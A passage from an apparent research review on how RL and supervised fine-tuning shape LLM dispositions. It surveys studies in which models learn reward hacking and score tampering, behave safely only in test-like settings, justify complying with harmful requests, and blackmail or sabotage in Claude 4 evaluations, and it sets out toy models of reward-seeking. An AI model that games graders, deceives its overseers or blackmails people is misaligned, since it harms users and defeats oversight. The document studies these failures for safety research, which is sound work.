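These figures don't include the operations needed to write the solutions. A 32-billion-parameter teacher needs about 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations to write one 4,000-token answer, which is more than the student needs to learn from it. If researchers keep only correct answers, the teacher may need many attempts at a hard problem. Even if both arms use the same number of operations, they may not learn the same amount, since SFT has a target for every token and RL has only one score per answer.

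Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much the choice matters. They ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B with math problems, sampling 8 answers to each, and its average score on twelve other reasoning tasks rose from 33.8 to 43.8. They then trained supervised copies on datasets that matched the RL run in four different ways:

| What the dataset matches | Answers in the dataset | General reasoning |
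|---|---|---|
| All prompts | About 15,000 | Clearly worse than RL |
| Prompts that RL solved at least once | About 10,000 | Better than matching all prompts |
| Number of correct answers | About 39,000 | Slightly worse than RL |
| Total number of answers | About 138,000 | About as good as RL, or better |

RL appears to generalise better than SFT when an experiment matches only the prompts, but there is little difference when it matches the total number of answers. Hou and colleagues report a further experiment that rules out extra computation as the explanation. They think the larger datasets help because they contain more of the rarer ways of solving a problem.

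Leaving out the problems that RL never solved improved the results, even with a smaller dataset. GRPO learns nothing from these problems, so a supervised arm that includes them trains on material that had no effect in the RL arm.

Supervised training on the largest dataset would be a questionable control in a study of honesty. About 98,000 of the dataset's answers are wrong, and the supervised copy learns to imitate them along with the right ones. RL uses wrong answers too, but it makes them less likely. If the supervised copy became less honest, that could be because it was trained to write wrong solutions.

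### Training on math and testing on other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran an earlier comparison that matched only the prompts. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 math problems. One copy went through GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. Two others imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, which wrote them either in its "thinking" mode, with long reasoning, or without it. These are the average scores:

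| Type of test | Before training | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The averages for other reasoning are calculated from the paper's individual scores, because some of its printed averages, such as 60.0 for RL, do not match those scores.

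All three copies improved at math and other reasoning. On the non-reasoning tasks, the RL copy gained 7.5 points, while the supervised copies lost 24.6 and 16.7. These tasks test answering questions about a conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and recognising invented statements. The results show how differently RL and supervised training can affect behaviour far from the training problems, though none of the tasks measures lying or cheating.

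Some of the supervised copies' loss is probably due to the format of their answers. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented statements, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3% in the thinking copy and 3.3% in the other. The test asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so guessing should score about 50%. Scores this low suggest that the copies often failed to answer in the expected form.

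Huan and colleagues give an example of how this might happen. They asked the RL copy and a supervised copy for a resignation email, then counted the words and word fragments that the original model would have ranked differently. The RL copy's response had 14 and the supervised copy's had 158, including many like "Wait" and "Hmm". The supervised copy had apparently used its teacher's way of reasoning about math to write an email.

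The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* tentatively gives a similar explanation, that imitating another model forces the student into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses badly. The change seems shallow, because a little training on unrelated data restores the old style and recovers most of the lost performance. A change in honesty after imitation could be equally shallow, so it is worth testing whether the same brief training reverses it.

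In the comparison by Huan and colleagues, the RL copy trained on its own answers, with several per problem, and kept sampling new ones as it changed. The supervised copies trained on a fixed set of answers from another model. Any of these differences could explain the results, so the comparison doesn't show that rewards are better than imitation.

### Whose answers the model learns from

Researchers need a supervised arm trained on on-policy data, meaning text sampled from the model being trained, to separate the effect of the answers' source from that of the training method. This arm should do about as badly as imitation of Qwen3-32B if the RL method itself prevents the losses, and about as well as RL if the source of the text matters more. The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), supports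 the view that the source matters more. It identifies on-policy training as the main reason gains carry over to other domains, whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

This is less surprising than it may seem, because RL and imitation of a model's own correct answers are closely related. Suppose an answer *y* earns *r*(*y*) = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model gives it with probability π(*y*). The expected reward is the model's success rate *q*, and its gradient is

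$$\nabla q = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = q\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y) \mid y \text{ is right}\right]$$

The expectation on the right is the average update from imitating the model's own correct answers. So on any one problem, the first RL update points, on average, in the same direction as SFT on freshly sampled answers that a checker has accepted. Subtracting the group's average score, as GRPO does, doesn't change that direction. The methods diverge afterwards because RL samples new answers from the updated model, while a fixed SFT dataset still contains answers from the original model.

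The derivation also shows that rewards matter, because selecting the correct answers already uses the reward. If the checker accepts programs that cheat, a supervised arm that imitates every accepted answer will learn to cheat too.

A good study would therefore include several baselines, each closer to RL than the one before:

| Arm | Source of the answers | What it adds to the arm above |
|---|---|---|
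| Imitation of another model | A stronger model, filtered for correctness | |
| Imitation of own answers | The starting model, filtered for correctness | Text in the model's own style |
| Refreshed imitation | The current model, sampled again before each pass through the data | Text that keeps up with the model |
| RL | The current model, sampled at every step | Fresher text, and updates that make wrong answers less likely |

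Chen and colleagues, whose study of forgetting was mentioned in connection with the KL penalty, ran versions of all four. Imitating their outside teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, sometimes taught instruction following better than RL did, but it also caused the largest drop on other tasks. Imitating the starting model's own correct answers caused a smaller drop, though still considerably larger than RL's for a similar gain. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially.

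An overly high learning rate doesn't fully explain the forgetting. When Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own answers at a tenth of the original learning rate, it forgot less but also learned the new task less well, even with five times as many passes through the data.

A toy model illustrates a possible mechanism by treating old knowledge and a new task as two humps of a probability curve. Imitation has to spread probability over everything in the training text, which takes some away from the old hump. RL can move a small existing hump onto the new task and leave the old one nearly unchanged. When both methods had covered 90% of the new task, the model trained by imitation had lost 12 percentage points of overlap with the old hump, while the one trained by RL had lost almost none. This result depends on the model starting with two humps. When it started with only one,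 RL lost slightly more overlap than imitation (70 points against 64).

Hou and colleagues' results only partly support the case for on-policy data. Models given supervised training on one answer per problem did better on general reasoning when the answers came from an RL-trained version of their own starting model than when they came from Qwen3-14B. But in the best mix, 30% of the answers came from Qwen3-14B, and in the best mix for the largest dataset, 10% did. If only the text's familiarity to the model mattered, adding Qwen3-14B's answers should not have helped. The source, number and variety of the answers all seem to matter a great deal.

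The evidence is also mostly about abilities. For dispositions, the choice of baseline could decide the conclusion. In this invented example, the copies differ in how often they lie:

| Copy | Rate of lying |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% |
| Imitation of another model | 18% |
| Imitation of own answers | 12% |
| RL | 16% |

RL looks relatively harmless compared with training a model to imitate another model, but it raises lying by 4 points compared with training the model to imitate its own answers. The second comparison is the better test of RL because another model's style and habits can't account for the difference.

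### Whether exploits learned by RL last longer

RL might also differ from SFT in how firmly it establishes a behaviour. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests this with four "vulnerability games", training environments with a loophole that the instructions don't mention. In these games, models learned to:

- behave safely only in situations that resembled a test
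- overstate how likely their answers were to be correct
- copy text to raise an automatic score
- alter a score field that the environment had left exposed

Ordinary performance often stayed the same or even improved.

The researchers then used SFT to pass the exploits from a capable teacher model to other models. This worked, but in several cases the exploits were more persistent in models that had learned them through RL.

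So RL may not be gentler than imitation in every respect. A model might keep more of its general abilities after RL, but a bad habit learned through RL might also be harder to remove than one learned through imitation. The unfamiliar-style explanation would fit this pattern. If imitation mainly adds a borrowed style, further training could remove the style and the exploit together, whereas RL builds an exploit from behaviors the model already has.

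That explanation is speculative, and persistence is hard to compare fairly. Suppose an RL-trained model uses an exploit 90% of the time and its imitator 60% of the time, and the same corrective training halves both rates. The RL-trained model still uses the exploit more often (45% against 30%), even though its rate was no harder to reduce. Researchers should therefore compare models that start with equal rates of exploitation and, ideally, equal amounts of training.

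The answers used to train a supervised control should come from a model that has not been through the RL being studied. Hou and colleagues trained supervised copies to imitate an RL-trained model, which is useful for studying how well SFT can generalise. In a study of dispositions, however, such copies might inherit whatever RL had taught their teacher. If the RL model and its copy both lied more, researchers could wrongly conclude that RL was not responsible.

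### Safety losses in models trained by imitation

It is easiest to confuse the effects of RL with those of imitation when a study tests released "reasoning models", because developers train these with either method or both. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine such models on StrongREJECT. The models had been trained on math, code or similar subjects, without harmful content. The nine models gave harmful help on 60% to 95% of the requests, compared with less than 5% for the baseline models.

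In about 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, the model justified complying in its reasoning. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, a model might assume that the user was a security professional, although nothing in the request suggested this. When asked to classify the requests, the models still correctly labelled at least 95% of them as harmful.

It would be natural to cite this as evidence that RL on math and code damages safety. However, the training histories that Yong and Bach list do not support that reading:

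| Models | Training | Problem as evidence about RL |
|---|---|---|
| s1, three sizes | SFT | No RL |
| R1-distilled Qwen and Llama | SFT | No RL of their own |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | SFT and RL | Effects not separable |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Unknown | Method unknown |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | RL on an R1-distilled model | SFT came first |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | RL | Started from a raw base model |

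The main text describes Nemotron as trained only with RL, but a footnote explains that it started from a model that had already learned to imitate R1. Yong and Bach compared Nemotron with the model as it was before both imitation and RL, so the difference includes the effects of both.

UniReason, the RL-trained model from Huan and colleagues' math experiment, had no supervised stage, but it started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Yong and Bach list its starting model only as "Qwen3" and say that all their baselines complied with under 5% of requests. A base model would be unlikely to refuse that reliably; Olmo 3's base model, for example, gave unsafe answers to 39% of SORRY-Bench requests. The baseline was therefore probably the released assistant version of Qwen3. If so, the comparison makes UniReason appear to have lost safety training that it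 may never have had.

The nine models therefore provide no clean test of RL. The R1-distilled models may still reflect RL indirectly, since they imitate a model trained with it, but that would not mean that RL on math made them unsafe.

Yong and Bach's explanation is also based mainly on an imitation-trained model, s1.1-7B, which learned from about 1,000 worked solutions. They found that its internal activity leaned much more towards compliance than that of its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also had the model rewrite sentences in which it justified a harmful request. The original sentences raised the internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered the measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the rewritten ones barely changed either. This is good evidence that the justifications contribute to compliance in s1.1-7B, but it doesn't show that RL would produce the same justifications.

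The loss of safety was easy to prevent. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 solutions and retrained the model from the start, the share of harmful requests it helped with fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. In about 37% of its safe answers, the model still tried to justify the request but refused anyway.

Another result suggests that imitation matters more here than training on math. Cho and colleagues ran math RL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same starting model as s1.1-7B, and the share of harmful answers rose by only 2.3 points. However, their model learned little math, and the two studies used different requests and judges. A stronger test would train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same problems in three ways: with RL, by imitating R1's answers, and by imitating the model's own answers. The problems would need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement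 under all three methods.

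## Changing the order of alignment and capability training

Developers disagree about when each kind of training should happen. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with RL on math, puzzles and code first, and on chat, style and instruction following last. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes starting with RL from human feedback because this also helped the later math and code stages. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses a different order and argues that the best order depends on the model. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes training general capability first, then capability and safety together, because safety tended to fade when training on complex tasks came afterwards.

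### Reordering tests and persistence tests

A full reordering test applies two kinds of training, such as honesty training and capability RL, to copies of one starting model in three ways: honesty training first, capability RL first, and both mixed together. The data, graders and total amount of training stay the same, so only the timing differs.

Persistence tests are much more common. They apply A and then B, and ask how much of A's effect is left. If *Y* is the rate of lying, a natural measure is

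$$P = \frac{Y(A \to B) - Y(B)}{Y(A) - Y(B)}$$

Suppose a model lies 20% of the time after capability RL alone, 5% after honesty training alone, and 8% after honesty training followed by capability RL. *P* is then 0.8, so 80% of the benefit of honesty training persisted. A developer couldn't choose an order from this result alone, because the reverse order might give a rate of 4% or 15%, and mixing the two kinds of training might work better than either order.

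In an idealised case, the order makes no difference. RL with a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β). If B takes the model produced by A as its reference, the result of the two stages is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r_A(y)/\beta_A}\,e^{r_B(y)/\beta_B}$$

Stages A and B lead to the same optimum in either order, as does a single run that rewards *r<sub>A</sub>*/β<sub>A</sub> + *r<sub>B</sub>*/β<sub>B</sub> with a KL coefficient of 1. If A and B use different prompts, each stage changes only the answers to its own prompts, so the order still doesn't matter. Any effect of order must therefore come from differences between real training and this ideal.

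Two of these departures favour opposite orders. Training on one kind of prompt changes responses to others through the shared weights, so a later stage can partly overwrite an earlier one, which is a reason to put alignment training last. But RL can reinforce only behaviour that the model samples, so doing alignment training first may keep bad behaviour from appearing and being rewarded.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) calls this second effect a "safety buffer". The paper applies the same GRPO training to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B. The instruction-tuned versions were more resistant to becoming harmful, which the paper attributes to safety training. Earlier training does seem to have protected them, but it had also taught them to chat and follow instructions, so safety training may not be the whole reason.

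### Character training followed by RL that rewards cheating

Khursheed and colleagues ran a demanding test of whether character training persists through later RL. The constitutions they used to train gpt-oss-20b prohibited ever gaming an evaluation. After all three stages of character training, they ran RL on exploitable coding environments from Yudelson and Ivanov's study, where breaking that rule earned reward. They did three runs per model, each with 50 steps, 40 tasks per step and 8 attempts at each task.

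Character training did not stop the models from learning to cheat. On the short programming problems of ImpossibleBench, the original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The model with assigned rules reached 52%, and the one with value-grounded rules reached 13%. The researchers found that the difference between the two constitutions was within the variation between repeated runs, and they had to discard one of the three assigned-rules runs.

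The results were better on School of Reward Hacks, where each task takes a single turn and most involve writing, not code. After the same RL, the character-trained models' cheating rate there was still only around half that of gpt-oss-20b. The effect of character training therefore persisted on tasks unlike those in the RL, but not on similar ones.

The researchers also tried to keep rewarding the constitution during this RL by adding questions about it to every step and having a judge grade the answers. These questions made up about a quarter of the training tokens. In a control arm, they added ordinary chat requests instead, to separate the effect of the constitution from that of extra training. The models trained with constitution questions cheated on ImpossibleBench at least as much as those trained with chat requests. On School of Reward Hacks, they cheated less, at 26% and 24% compared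 with 37% for both control models. Rewarding the rule in conversation evidently helped in other single-turn tasks but not in agentic coding. Questions set in agentic environments might work better, but nobody has tested this.

A second kind of RL rewarded the models for answering harmful requests presented in a particular form. The character-trained models learned this more slowly than gpt-oss-20b but eventually became about as harmful. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change further but didn't stop it. A shorter experiment would have been misleading, as with Shen's mixed runs. The constitution's rule against causing harm doesn't seem to explain the delay, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule was slowed about as much.

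Character training had other lasting effects. The character-trained models' reasoning usually included an argument that their rules did not cover the harmful request, while gpt-oss-20b's reasoning often included no justification. Lying on MASK rose in gpt-oss-20b after this RL but barely rose in the character-trained models.

Persistence also varied between traits taught in the same way. Each constitution gave the model arbitrary preferences for certain cheeses and for American companies. The cheese preference mostly survived later RL, but the preference for American companies often eroded after ordinary bug fixing, and even when the judge was still rewarding it. A single persistence rate for "character training" would therefore be misleading.

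### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests:

- The training meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Other training, such as capability training, had generalised badly.
- Safety training had gaps, so in agentic situations the models fell back on expectations about AI from their pretraining text.

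They think the last of these is largely responsible. If they are right, capability RL was not the main cause of one of the best-known examples of bad behaviour in a language model.

Better safety data greatly reduced misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. The model misbehaved in 22% of runs on three tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered this to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. These results don't show what caused the misbehaviour, because the same examples might also have fixed it if capability training had produced it.

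The researchers also changed what a base model expected of AI systems. Synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A result from Sonnet 4 supports the explanation more directly than this remedy does. The model behaved worse on a sabotage test when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. One would expect this if safety training had attached good behaviour to the character of Claude and left older expectations about AI in place. The result doesn't rule out that capability training made those expectations more influential.

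The remaining premise is that gains from earlier training survive RL. The researchers prepared four snapshots of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class:

| Snapshot | Constitution documents | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Generic chat and agentic data, mostly benign tasks such as math and coding |
| Documents only | Yes | The same generic data |
| Documents and harmlessness | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
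| Documents and values | Yes | Questions about the model's values and beliefs |

Kutasov and colleagues then ran RL on each snapshot, using a subset of their harmlessness environments. The advantages of the constitution documents and the better supervised data lasted through RL, and alignment improved even in the baseline. They conclude that neither the behavioural training nor the capability training caused the problem.

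This is reasonable evidence about the behavioural training, because the baseline should have got worse if the harmlessness environments had been rewarding something like blackmail. As noted earlier, it provides little evidence about capability training, because it tested persistence only under more training of the same kind.

The 65% blackmail rate is better evidence against the capability explanation. The model with that rate appears to have had only pretraining and a little supervised training on chat transcripts. If so, a model can blackmail people very often without any capability RL of its own. This evidence isn't decisive, because the transcripts came from Anthropic's production RL mix and could have passed on habits that another model learned there. Capability RL might also worsen a problem it did not create. Training the same four snapshots in capability environments would test the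 capability explanation much more directly.

The researchers do not claim their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it. Khursheed and colleagues' results suggest this caution is justified.

### Why the persistence results disagree

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues followed alignment training with capability training. They trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AI systems choose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text in which AI systems choose the misaligned action, and gave a third copy neither kind of text. They then gave all three copies supervised training and RL on math, code and question answering, with no safety training.

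The results depended on how closely a test resembled the documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order even after RL. On most of the chat tests, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned documents did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On agentic tests, including tests for scheming and cheating on impossible coding tasks, all three copies had similar average scores.

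Other researchers cite this as an example of capability training erasing the effects of alignment training. Korbak and colleagues say that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, but their results show at least as clearly that the effects never generalized far. If the content of the misaligned documents had carried over, the model should have done worse on chat tests, but it did slightly better. Perhaps both sets of documents just made the model more aware of alignment as a topic.

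During RL with no safety training in the same experiment, alignment improved on every chat test except the one for blackmail. So capability RL did not generally make this model less aligned, but the exception is the behaviour that Kutasov and colleagues were trying to explain. The blackmail test covers only one scenario, so its result is weak evidence either way.

A result from Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues' *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) seems to point the other way. As Khursheed and colleagues summarise it, training against scheming weakened only slightly under further capability RL. The designs differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

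| Study | Alignment training | Later training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents and supervised examples | RL on harmlessness | Gains persisted |
| Schoen and colleagues | Training against scheming | Capability RL | Gains weakened slightly |
| Korbak and colleagues | Documents about AI behaviour | Supervised training and RL on math, code and question answering | Effect remained only on similar questions |
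| Khursheed and colleagues | Documents, supervised examples and RL | RL that rewards cheating | Little protection on coding tasks, some elsewhere |

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that alignment training persists when later RL does not reward the opposite behaviour. This fits their own result and those of Kutasov and Schoen, but it fits Korbak's less well, since ordinary math and code problems do not reward misaligned behaviour. The kind of alignment training probably helps explain the difference. Schoen and colleagues targeted the behaviour itself, while Korbak and colleagues only described it in documents and left out any later safety training that might have built on those documents.

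*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) varied the later training directly. Its models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. One model was trained on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) had similarly found that models trained on different documents can learn different values from the same fine-tuning.

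But replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut the rate from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. If this holds for capability RL, a few exploitable tasks in an otherwise sound mix could act as opposing training, and asking the model about its values would not reveal the change.

Baines and colleagues also found that the effect can shrink without any opposing examples. On a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised training followed, but by only 8 points when RL without written reasoning followed. Most conditions had one seed, and the task is simple, so the exact sizes may not mean much. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that an effect that lasts through supervised training will also last through RL.

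### Experiments that reverse the order

No published study seems to have compared all three orders with capability RL as one of the two kinds of training and measured the effect on a disposition. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) compares RL on math followed by code with RL on both together, but reports only capability benchmarks. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B on the same safety reasoning data at different stages. Using the data in supervised fine-tuning left the attack success rate unchanged at 22.8%, while using it in midtraining cut the rate to 7.5%. This suggests that timing can matter a great deal, but the experiment moved only the safety data and did not swap it with a stage of capability RL.

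Studies of preference tuning come closer. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on helpfulness and harmlessness in both orders. The table shows how often the final model favoured the better answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change:

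| Order | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 59.7% | 55.4% |

In both orders, the second stage partly undid the first. For example, helpfulness training lowered harmlessness from 67.0%. Training on harmlessness first still gave slightly better final results on both measures, so an objective did not always score higher when it was trained last. The differences are only about two points and could easily be noise. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) gives a similar result for a different method, with an average score of 86.25% for harmlessness first and 82.09% for helpfulness first.

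The strength of the first stage also matters. When Bhandari and colleagues used another safety dataset with a much clearer training signal, harmlessness stayed at about 96% after helpfulness training. All their figures come from the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, so its behaviour might change more or less than the figures do.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) measured behaviour and came closest to a full reordering test. He used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on agentic tasks with simulated tools, with three seeds per condition. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a drug without saying by how much. A safe agent asks for the new dose instead of guessing it. Separate scores from 0 to 3 measure safety and helpfulness.

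By the persistence measure defined above, 84% of the safety gains remained after later helpfulness training. When safety training came last, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains remained, and the models ended up about as safe as if they had trained on safety alone. Training on safety last therefore made models somewhat safer, by about a sixth of the gap between safety-only and helpfulness-only training, but the order mattered far less than whether a model had safety training at all.

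The starting models may explain part of this asymmetry. They scored between 1.8 and 2.7 for helpfulness but only 0.9 to 1.7 for safety, so safety training had more to change. Plaut also acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, which would make it a weak test of whether safety persists. Capability RL that greatly improves a model's skills could disrupt safety much more.

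The arm that trained on both goals at once did no better than the others at combining safety with helpfulness. But it used a new set of pairs, chosen by the average of the two scores, instead of mixing the two original datasets. The new set had only 10% to 14% as many pairs as the original two combined, so even with three passes through the data instead of one, this arm had less than half as much training as the sequential arms. A fair comparison would shuffle the two original datasets together and train on all the pairs.

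## Whether the variety of environments matters more than any single domain

Removing one domain from an RL mix may change a model's behaviour very little, even when the mix as a whole caused that behaviour. This could happen if the behaviour depends on how many different environments the model trains on, because a large mix stays varied after losing any one domain.

Researchers have developed this idea furthest for reward-seeking, which means choosing behaviour according to what the model believes its grader rewards. Given a coding problem, a reward-seeker would work out what the tests probably check and write code to pass those checks. Definitions differ in strictness. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, describes reward-seekers as models that come to care about whatever produces their reward instead of the intended task. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post presenting a mathematical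 toy model, counts a language model as a reward-seeker only if it habitually reasons about wanting reward, across a set of environments, and acts accordingly.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can find an exploit by chance and have it reinforced without reasoning about the grader, and a reward-seeking model will do the task properly if that is the best way to score. The concern with reward-seeking is that, in situations unlike training, what the model expects to be rewarded may differ from what anyone wants.

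RL could favour reward-seeking because working out what the grader rewards helps in any task where the model can guess how it will be scored, whereas a trick for parsing test files helps only in some coding tasks. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar point about motivations in general, which it describes as characterising "the writer more than the situation". However, a model can also score well without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training situation.

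### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. Let *p* be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, *S* the average reward of such attempts and *L* the average reward of the others. *L* measures "local skill", meaning habits that work in one environment but may not help in another. The expected reward is

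$$R = pS + (1-p)L$$

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1 and can change during training. Let *z*, *x* and *y* be the log-odds of *p*, *S* and *L*. Gradient ascent on the reward then changes them at these rates:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha_z\,p(1-p)(S-L), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x\,p\,S(1-S), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_y\,(1-p)\,L(1-L)$$

The constants α, called "learnabilities", set how fast each quantity responds to training. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the alternative. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so a model that rarely seeks reward mostly improves its local skill. If *L* overtakes *S* before *p* has grown much, reward-seeking dies out. Reward-seeking can still prevail in a single environment if it starts with a large enough advantage, or if its skill improves fast enough to catch up.

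With *N* similar environments, training in one also affects behavior in the others. If a fraction *c* of each update transfers, the learnability α becomes α[1 + (*N* − 1)*c*], where *c* can differ between *z*, *x* and *y*. Adding environments therefore increases learnability by the largest factor for whichever quantity transfers best.

The boundary between the two outcomes has a simple approximation when reward-seeking starts out rare. Dividing the first rate by the third removes time from the equations, and *S* hardly changes while *p* is small. Integrating until *L* catches up with *S* gives

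$$\frac{\alpha_z[1+(N-1)c_z]}{\alpha_y[1+(N-1)c_y]} \approx \frac{1}{p_0 I}, \qquad I = \int_{L_0}^{S_0} \frac{S_0-L}{L^2(1-L)^2}\,dL$$

where the subscript 0 marks starting values. Reward-seeking wins if the left side is larger.

Suppose reward-seeking attempts earn 0.8 at first and other attempts earn 0.2, the model seeks reward 1% of the time, and every learnability is 1. In a single environment, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate of 0.006 and those of the local skill at 0.16, about 27 times as fast, so the model learns the local skill instead of reward-seeking. Now suppose that half of each update to reward-seeking transfers between environments, but neither skill transfers. Then *I* is about 3.9, so the boundary is at about 50 environments. With 25 environments, reward-seeking peaks at around 2% of attempts and then declines. With 100, reward-seeking takes over when the local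 skill has reached only 0.34.

If the model had started out seeking reward 0.1% of the time, the boundary would be about 500 environments. In simulations in *Physics of RL*, the boundary also moves to more environments when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and it is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

The post also reports simulations of up to 10,000 different environments, with more transfer between similar ones. Variety still favoured reward-seeking, provided reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The numbers of environments in these simulations don't mean much, because the post rescales the distances between environments to keep the boundary within a convenient range.

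Those two conditions are also where the argument is weakest. Knowing that a grader rewards correct proofs doesn't help a model that can't write one, so reward-seeking may depend on the same skills it is supposed to compete with. One reader of the post argued that the model should then develop the local skill instead, because the equations leave out the downside of extra reasoning about the grader. The post suggests nearly the opposite, that reward-seeking would spread more easily if it could draw on local skills. The answer probably depends on how much a model gains from thinking about the grader once it is good at the task. That gain may be close to zero when the grader is a sound answer checker.

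Another reader pointed out that arithmetic and checking one's work also help across many environments. If variety favours general strategies, it should favour harmless and useful ones too. In the equations, only an assumed advantage in reward distinguishes reward-seeking from these other strategies.

### Measuring which traits training favours

The toy model assumes its advantages and transfer rates. A more empirical approach is to measure how strongly training favours a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Let *s* be the score of an answer on some trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω is 1, so the change in the average trait score is

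$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

If 10% of answers show a trait and training makes those answers 20% more likely, the trait rises by 2 percentage points. The paper estimates the covariance from sampled answers to held-out prompts and compares it with the directly measured change. One experiment varied the accuracy of hints between training conditions, with three seeds per condition, and measured how much wrong hints influenced the model.

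The equation holds for any trait that is visible in the answer, whatever caused the change. On held-out prompts, ω reflects everything the model trained on, so the covariance alone can't show which environment caused the change. Identifying that environment still requires separate experimental arms.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper also reports empirical checks across several RL pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This prediction could fail even if the framework describes the pressures correctly, for example if reward-seeking transfers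 poorly between real environments. It therefore needs a test in which only the variety of environments changes.

The available comparisons of reward-seeking in real models don't isolate the effect of variety. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that o3 sided more with its grader after more RL, while vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3, whose RL covers four domains. Even if o3 trained on a much more varied mix, the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the different results to variety.

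### What the starting model contributes

In the numerical example, making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start had the same effect on the outcome as removing about nine tenths of the environments. A July 2026 toy model from the research group Geodesic looks more closely at the starting point. It covers a single task with three possible actions. If the model takes action *i* with probability π<sub>*i*</sub>, the action earns *r*<sub>*i*</sub> and the average reward is *r̄*, training changes the action's score θ<sub>*i*</sub> at the rate

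$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

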